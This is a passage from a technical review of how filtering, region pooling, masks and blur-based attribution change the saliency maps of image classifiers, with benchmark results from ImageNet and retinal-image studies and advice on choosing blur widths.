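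The shapes in the filtered map may come from the photograph rather than the model. The filter spreads the strip's attribution inward and stops it at the heart's outline, so the network may seem to have recognized the whole heart. Even random scores can produce convincing shapes, because their averages differ slightly from region to region and rescaling makes those differences visible. Applying the same filter to random scores, or to the map of a network with random weights, shows how much of the filtered map comes from the photograph.

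The photograph does not help preserve faint evidence either. If a lesion is only 10 gray levels darker than its surroundings, the filter blurs it almost as much as a Gaussian filter would.

A guided filter uses the photograph differently. In each small window, it models the scores as $aI+b$, a multiple of the photograph's brightness plus a constant, with

$$a=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(I,M)}{\operatorname{var}(I)+\varepsilon}$$

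The constant $b$ keeps the window's average score unchanged. A larger $\varepsilon$ gives a smoother result. The filter copies detail from the photograph into the map where the scores are related to brightness. Elsewhere, $a$ is near zero and the filter returns a local average.

This makes input times gradient a poor match for a guided filter, because the method already multiplies the gradient by the photograph. If the gradient is the same all along a picket fence, the raw map is a scaled copy of the fence, and the filter reproduces every picket. The sharp pickets are not evidence that the network responded to pickets.

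Both filters are fast and need no further runs of the model. However, they generally alter the map's total, so filtered Integrated Gradients scores no longer add up exactly to the change in the network's output.

### Scoring regions instead of pixels

*SWAG* argues that the individual pixels of a gradient map may be too small a unit for an explanation, and that the cells of a Grad-CAM map are too large. It averages gradients over superpixels, which are small groups of similar neighboring pixels.

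XRAI, the region-based method in the medical comparison described earlier, also pools pixel scores. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, explain that XRAI divides the photograph into segments without consulting the model. It then averages two Integrated Gradients maps, one with a black baseline and one with a white baseline, and groups the resulting attributions by segment.

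Xu and colleagues also tested the attributions without grouping, which isolates its effect. They measured agreement with human markings by AUC, which is 1 if every pixel inside the marked area ranks above every pixel outside it. Grouping raised the AUC from 0.729 to 0.836 on ImageNet photographs but lowered it from 0.818 to 0.805 on retinal images. They concluded that XRAI gives up some faithfulness for maps that look more coherent on natural images, and that this trade-off does not help with retinal disease. The ImageNet markings were boxes, which favor methods that fill in whole objects.

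Pooling scores across a segment can hide a lesion. If a microaneurysm covers 12 pixels of a 400-pixel segment and the rest of the segment scores zero, the average is 3% of the lesion's score. The map then shows a faint patch about 33 times the size of the lesion. The lesion stays distinct on the map only if the segmentation separates it from the surrounding retina.

*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) scores shapes directly instead of pooling pixel scores. It applies every possible brightness threshold to a grayscale image, collects the connected bright and dark areas, and fills any holes in them. The resulting shapes are either separate or nested. For example, the white face of a clock can be one shape, and each black numeral another shape inside it.

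The method then covers different combinations of shapes with mid-gray and runs the model on each altered image. A shape's contribution is its Shapley value, the average change in the class score when the shape is added to a combination of the others. There are too many combinations to test them all, so MorphoSHAP estimates the values from 1,024 of them. In the heatmap, each pixel's score is the sum of the contributions of the shapes that contain it.

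MorphoSHAP averaged 0.876 on insertion and 0.126 on deletion across three networks on ImageNet, compared with 0.685 and 0.253 for Grad-CAM. It had the best insertion score on four of five datasets and the best deletion score on three. But the comparison is uneven, because Prabhakaran and colleagues inserted and deleted whole shapes for MorphoSHAP and pixels or regions for the other methods. One shape can cover more than half of an image, so a single deletion step may remove most of the object.

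MorphoSHAP also discards some detail before it scores anything. To limit the number of shapes, it drops any that overlap by more than 50% with those already selected. Raising this limit to 90% improved insertion from 0.875 to 0.902 and deletion from 0.244 to 0.213 on a sample of 200 images, but the time per image, including the tests, rose from 3.1 to 7.6 seconds. Without the tests, the standard version took 0.13 seconds per image.

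In a study, 43 participants preferred MorphoSHAP's heatmap to three others in 60% of trials. But when shown only the part of a photograph that a method rated most important, they identified the object correctly 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP and 91.7% with Grad-CAM. Prabhakaran and colleagues expect MorphoSHAP to work less well when a network relies on fine textures without distinct shapes.

### Smooth masks and why they keep too much

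Another approach searches for the smallest part of an image that the model needs. Fong and Vedaldi introduced it in 2017, and Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, summarize their method as

$$\max_m\;\mathbb E_u\big[\Phi_c(x\odot m+(1-m)\odot u)\big]-\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is the image, and the mask $m$ gives each pixel a value from 0 (replace) to 1 (keep). The replacement $u$ can be a constant color, noise or a blurred copy of the image, and $\Phi_c$ is the model's probability for the class. The last term penalizes keeping pixels. The method starts from an initial mask and repeatedly adjusts its values to raise the total.

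If each pixel's mask value can vary freely, the search may find a pattern that triggers the class without explaining it. In one photograph of a barn, an unrestricted mask produced the shape of an artificial barn. Fong and Vedaldi therefore started from a coarse mask, enlarged it to the size of the image, and added a penalty on total variation to favor smooth masks. They also used the reverse version of the search. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022) describes it as looking for the smallest smooth mask that makes the class score drop considerably when the area it selects is blurred.

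*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), by Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, replaced the earlier method's penalties with constraints. It fixes how much of the image the mask may cover, for example 20%, and considers only masks with a guaranteed minimum smoothness.

The smoothness prevents artificial objects, but it also keeps the mask from separating patterns that lie close together. If the mask barely changes over 20 pixels, it must keep or remove a harp string together with the child behind it. An unrestricted pixel mask would not always solve this problem, because an important edge and an unimportant texture can share the same pixels.

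### ShearletX masks patterns instead of pixels

Kolek and colleagues' method, ShearletX, represents the image as a weighted sum of shearlets, which are small patterns that vary in position, size, shape and direction. Many shearlets are long and thin, so a few can describe an edge that would need many rounder patterns. The mask then reduces or removes individual shearlets. It can keep an edge and remove a texture at the same place because different shearlets represent them.

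ShearletX searches for a mask that gives a high class probability, with penalties on the number of shearlets kept (the sparsity constraint) and the total brightness of the masked image. The brightness penalty removes blurry areas that the classifier does not need. The search has no penalty for sharp detail. The result is a partial picture made of the remaining edges, textures and smooth areas. Colors may be wrong where they did not matter to the classifier, but in one example ShearletX kept the brown head of an English foxhound.

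Kolek and colleagues prove that masking shearlets cannot create new edges in an idealized image with unlimited resolution. Where such an image has no edge, the weights of the shearlets shrink very quickly as the shearlets get finer, and a mask cannot slow this. Real images have a limited number of pixels, so they also counted edges that appeared in an explanation but not in the photograph.

On 500 ImageNet photographs, smooth masks created almost no false edges, ShearletX created slightly more, and unrestricted masks created far more. ShearletX also kept more class probability than smooth masks per unit of image information kept, on all three measures of information, including one based directly on pixel values. This score is close to what ShearletX optimizes, so its advantage is unsurprising.

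Insertion and deletion are more independent tests. Kolek and colleagues ranked pixels by their brightness in the ShearletX picture and tested 50 photographs on three networks. ShearletX had the best insertion curve on two of the networks, but its deletion curves were not the best.

A ShearletX picture can be sharp and still have low coverage, because the method searches for sufficient evidence rather than all the evidence. If a photograph contains two dogs and either is enough for the label, removing one makes the explanation smaller with little effect on the prediction. The network may still have used the dog that is missing from the picture. ShearletX is also slow. In one comparison it took 54 seconds per image, while a smooth mask took 12 seconds and Integrated Gradients took 0.3.

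### Smoothing the masks in RISE

RISE uses many random masks instead of searching for one, and calculates the attribution of pixel $i$ as

$$a_i=\frac{\mathbb E[f(x\odot M)\,M_i]}{\mathbb E[M_i]}$$

where $M$ is a random mask, $M_i$ is its value at the pixel, and $f$ is the model's output. This formula, given in *Explaining by Removing*, shows what happens if one blurs the masks. Averaging and blurring can be done in either order, so blurring each mask in the numerator gives the same result as averaging the unblurred masks, with the same model outputs, and blurring that average. Away from the image borders, the denominator is nearly constant. The finished map is therefore a blurred map of the original mask regions and has the same limits on detail as any other. But the model itself saw the soft-edged masks, so the scores do not depend on its response to artificial sharp edges.

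Pihlgren and Främling (2025), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method*, tested many combinations of settings, with RISE as the baseline, to find out which settings make some methods that alter the image perform better than others. They concluded that segmentation and smoothing matter more than which of these methods is used. A comparison of two such methods can therefore mislead if their masks differ in smoothness.

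The masks can even determine the entire map. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) found that when an object nearly fills the image, RISE returns almost the same map for every photograph. This map looks clean and smooth, but it is close to the plain average of the masks and contains almost no information about the photograph. This could happen if the masks all leave enough of the object visible for the model to give similar outputs, because every mask then gets about the same weight.

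### Attribution across scales

Blur Integrated Gradients, Xu and colleagues' own method, blurs the photograph instead of the map. It starts with a copy so blurred that nothing in it is recognizable, sharpens it step by step, and gives each pixel credit for the resulting changes in the output:

$$\text{BlurIG}(x,y)=\int_{\infty}^{0}\frac{\partial F(L)}{\partial L(x,y)}\;\frac{\partial L(x,y)}{\partial\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

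$F$ is the model's output, and $L$ is the photograph blurred by an amount set by $\alpha$. The first factor is the model's sensitivity to the pixel at that level of blur. The second is the rate at which the pixel changes with the blur, which is large at edges and spots of about the same size as the blur. Adding up all the steps gives an ordinary saliency map, while adding up only some of them gives a map for details of a certain size.

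In examples from ImageNet, most of the attribution for a Maltese dog arose as the blur decreased from σ = 3 to 0, while most of the attribution for a steel arch bridge arose as it decreased from σ = 6 to 3. The dogs and bridges filled similar shares of their photographs, so the difference suggests that the network used finer detail to recognize the breed than to recognize the bridge. A single blurred map would not show this difference.

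Xu and colleagues chose blurring because it removes features without creating new ones, whereas a path that starts from random noise can pass through images with spurious features. They looked at the last wrong label the network gave before settling on the correct one. On the path from blurred to sharp, this label was slightly closer to the correct one in a standard hierarchy of word meanings, with an average distance of 8.59 compared with 9.17 on the noise path.

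Their retinal example contained microaneurysms, hemorrhages and hard exudates. Grad-CAM was too coarse to show them properly. Integrated Gradients with a random baseline marked some of the exudates, but also an overexposed spot caused by the camera. Blur Integrated Gradients marked the lesions but not the spot. A doctor would prefer that map, but the example does not show whether the spot affected the network's prediction.

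The scores on 141 retinal images with expert outlines show only a small advantage:

| Method | AUC (higher is better) | F1 (higher is better) | Mean error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.831 | 0.293 | 0.061 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.828 | 0.307 | 0.062 |
| Integrated Gradients, random baselines | 0.827 | 0.344 | 0.060 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.817 | 0.249 | 0.058 |
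| XRAI | 0.805 | 0.285 | 0.068 |

Blur Integrated Gradients has the best AUC, by 0.003, but is not best on the other two measures. Its main benefit is therefore the information it gives about scale, since its maps are not clearly more accurate. It also highlights shape more than color. On a photograph of a baboon, it emphasized the outline of the head and limbs, while Integrated Gradients with a grayscale baseline highlighted the pink face. It needs about as much computation as Integrated Gradients, with one gradient computation for each level of blur.

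### Smoothing the network during training

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* aims for clearer raw maps by changing how the network learns. It combines adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network, with feature-map smoothing. The smoothing comes after the first block of layers, where a Gaussian filter blurs the intermediate values. The network then adds a learned mixture of the blurred values to the originals, so sharp information can still pass through.

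The study compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with smoothing. It used Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette:

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, Imagenette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
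| ROAD score, plain gradient, Imagenette | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| ROAD score, Integrated Gradients, Imagenette | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

A higher ROAD score is better here. Adding smoothing raised it for the plain gradient on all three datasets but lowered it for Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST and Imagenette. These comparisons are between different networks, which may react differently to missing pixels.

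Adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels, and smoothing preserved most of this effect, so the maps did not simply become blurrier. But adversarial training also made the maps change more relative to changes in the output, and smoothing reversed only part of this increase on every dataset. The study did not test smoothing with ordinary training, so it does not show what smoothing does by itself.

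Sixty-five graduate students rated plain gradient maps for images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On a scale of 1 to 5, their trust in the classification averaged 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 for adversarial training with smoothing. On unaltered images from these datasets, the two adversarially trained networks made about twice as many mistakes as the ordinary one. They resisted deliberately altered images far better, but the maps that participants judged show neither a network's accuracy nor its resistance to such changes. A clear map can therefore make people trust a less accurate model.

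This approach suits someone who is still choosing a model and wants it to resist altered images. It cannot explain a network already in use, because retraining produces a different network that may rely on different evidence.

### Choosing a width and showing the result

If a Gaussian blur is still the practical choice, the smallest piece of evidence that matters should determine its width, σ. The center of a round spot keeps at least half its brightness if σ is at most 0.42 times the spot's diameter. For a long line, the limit is 0.74 times the line's width. Two equally bright points remain separate peaks only if σ is less than half the distance between them.

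Suppose a reader needs to see microaneurysms 4 pixels across. The σ can then be at most about 1.7, which removes a 2-pixel checkerboard almost completely but leaves a vision transformer's 16-pixel grid at about 80% of its height. Reducing that grid to 5% requires a σ of 6.2, which also reduces the center of the microaneurysm to 5% of its height. No single width works, so the reader needs the raw map or a different explanation method. FORGrad's rule, which picks the cut-off with the best average insertion and deletion scores, would not reveal this conflict because it does not include the size of the evidence.

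Showing the raw map next to the filtered one lets a reader check whether a broad patch was originally one region or several dots. The raw map may need clipping to be readable. Both maps should have a labeled scale, because rescaling hides how much the blur lowered the peaks.

Blurring the map at several widths, for example σ = 1, 2, 4 and 8, shows more than blurring it at one. Subtracting each blurred map from the next sharper one, up to the raw map, separates the details by size. These difference maps and the most blurred map add up exactly to the raw map, so nothing is lost. The finest difference map will contain noise as well as small evidence, but it no longer hides the broad regions. A slider for the width takes less space than maps side by side, but it makes it easy to stop at whichever width gives the expected picture. Choosing a default width in advance, based on the size of the evidence,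 reduces that risk.

The caption should give the filter width and the image size, because a σ of 4 pixels on an image 224 pixels wide is equivalent to about 9 pixels on one 512 pixels wide. It should also describe how negative scores are handled. A complete caption might read: "Integrated Gradients, black baseline; signed scores blurred with σ = 1.5 pixels on a 512-pixel image; negative values then hidden."

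Only part of this advice has been tested with readers. In the study by Sundararajan and colleagues, ophthalmologists compared plain maps, clipped maps and outlines, but not different filter widths. Xu and colleagues recommend a series of maps at different scales instead of a single map, but they only illustrate the idea and don't test it on readers. The limits on σ come from the arithmetic of a Gaussian blur. They ensure that a spot keeps half its height, but a doctor may still not notice it.
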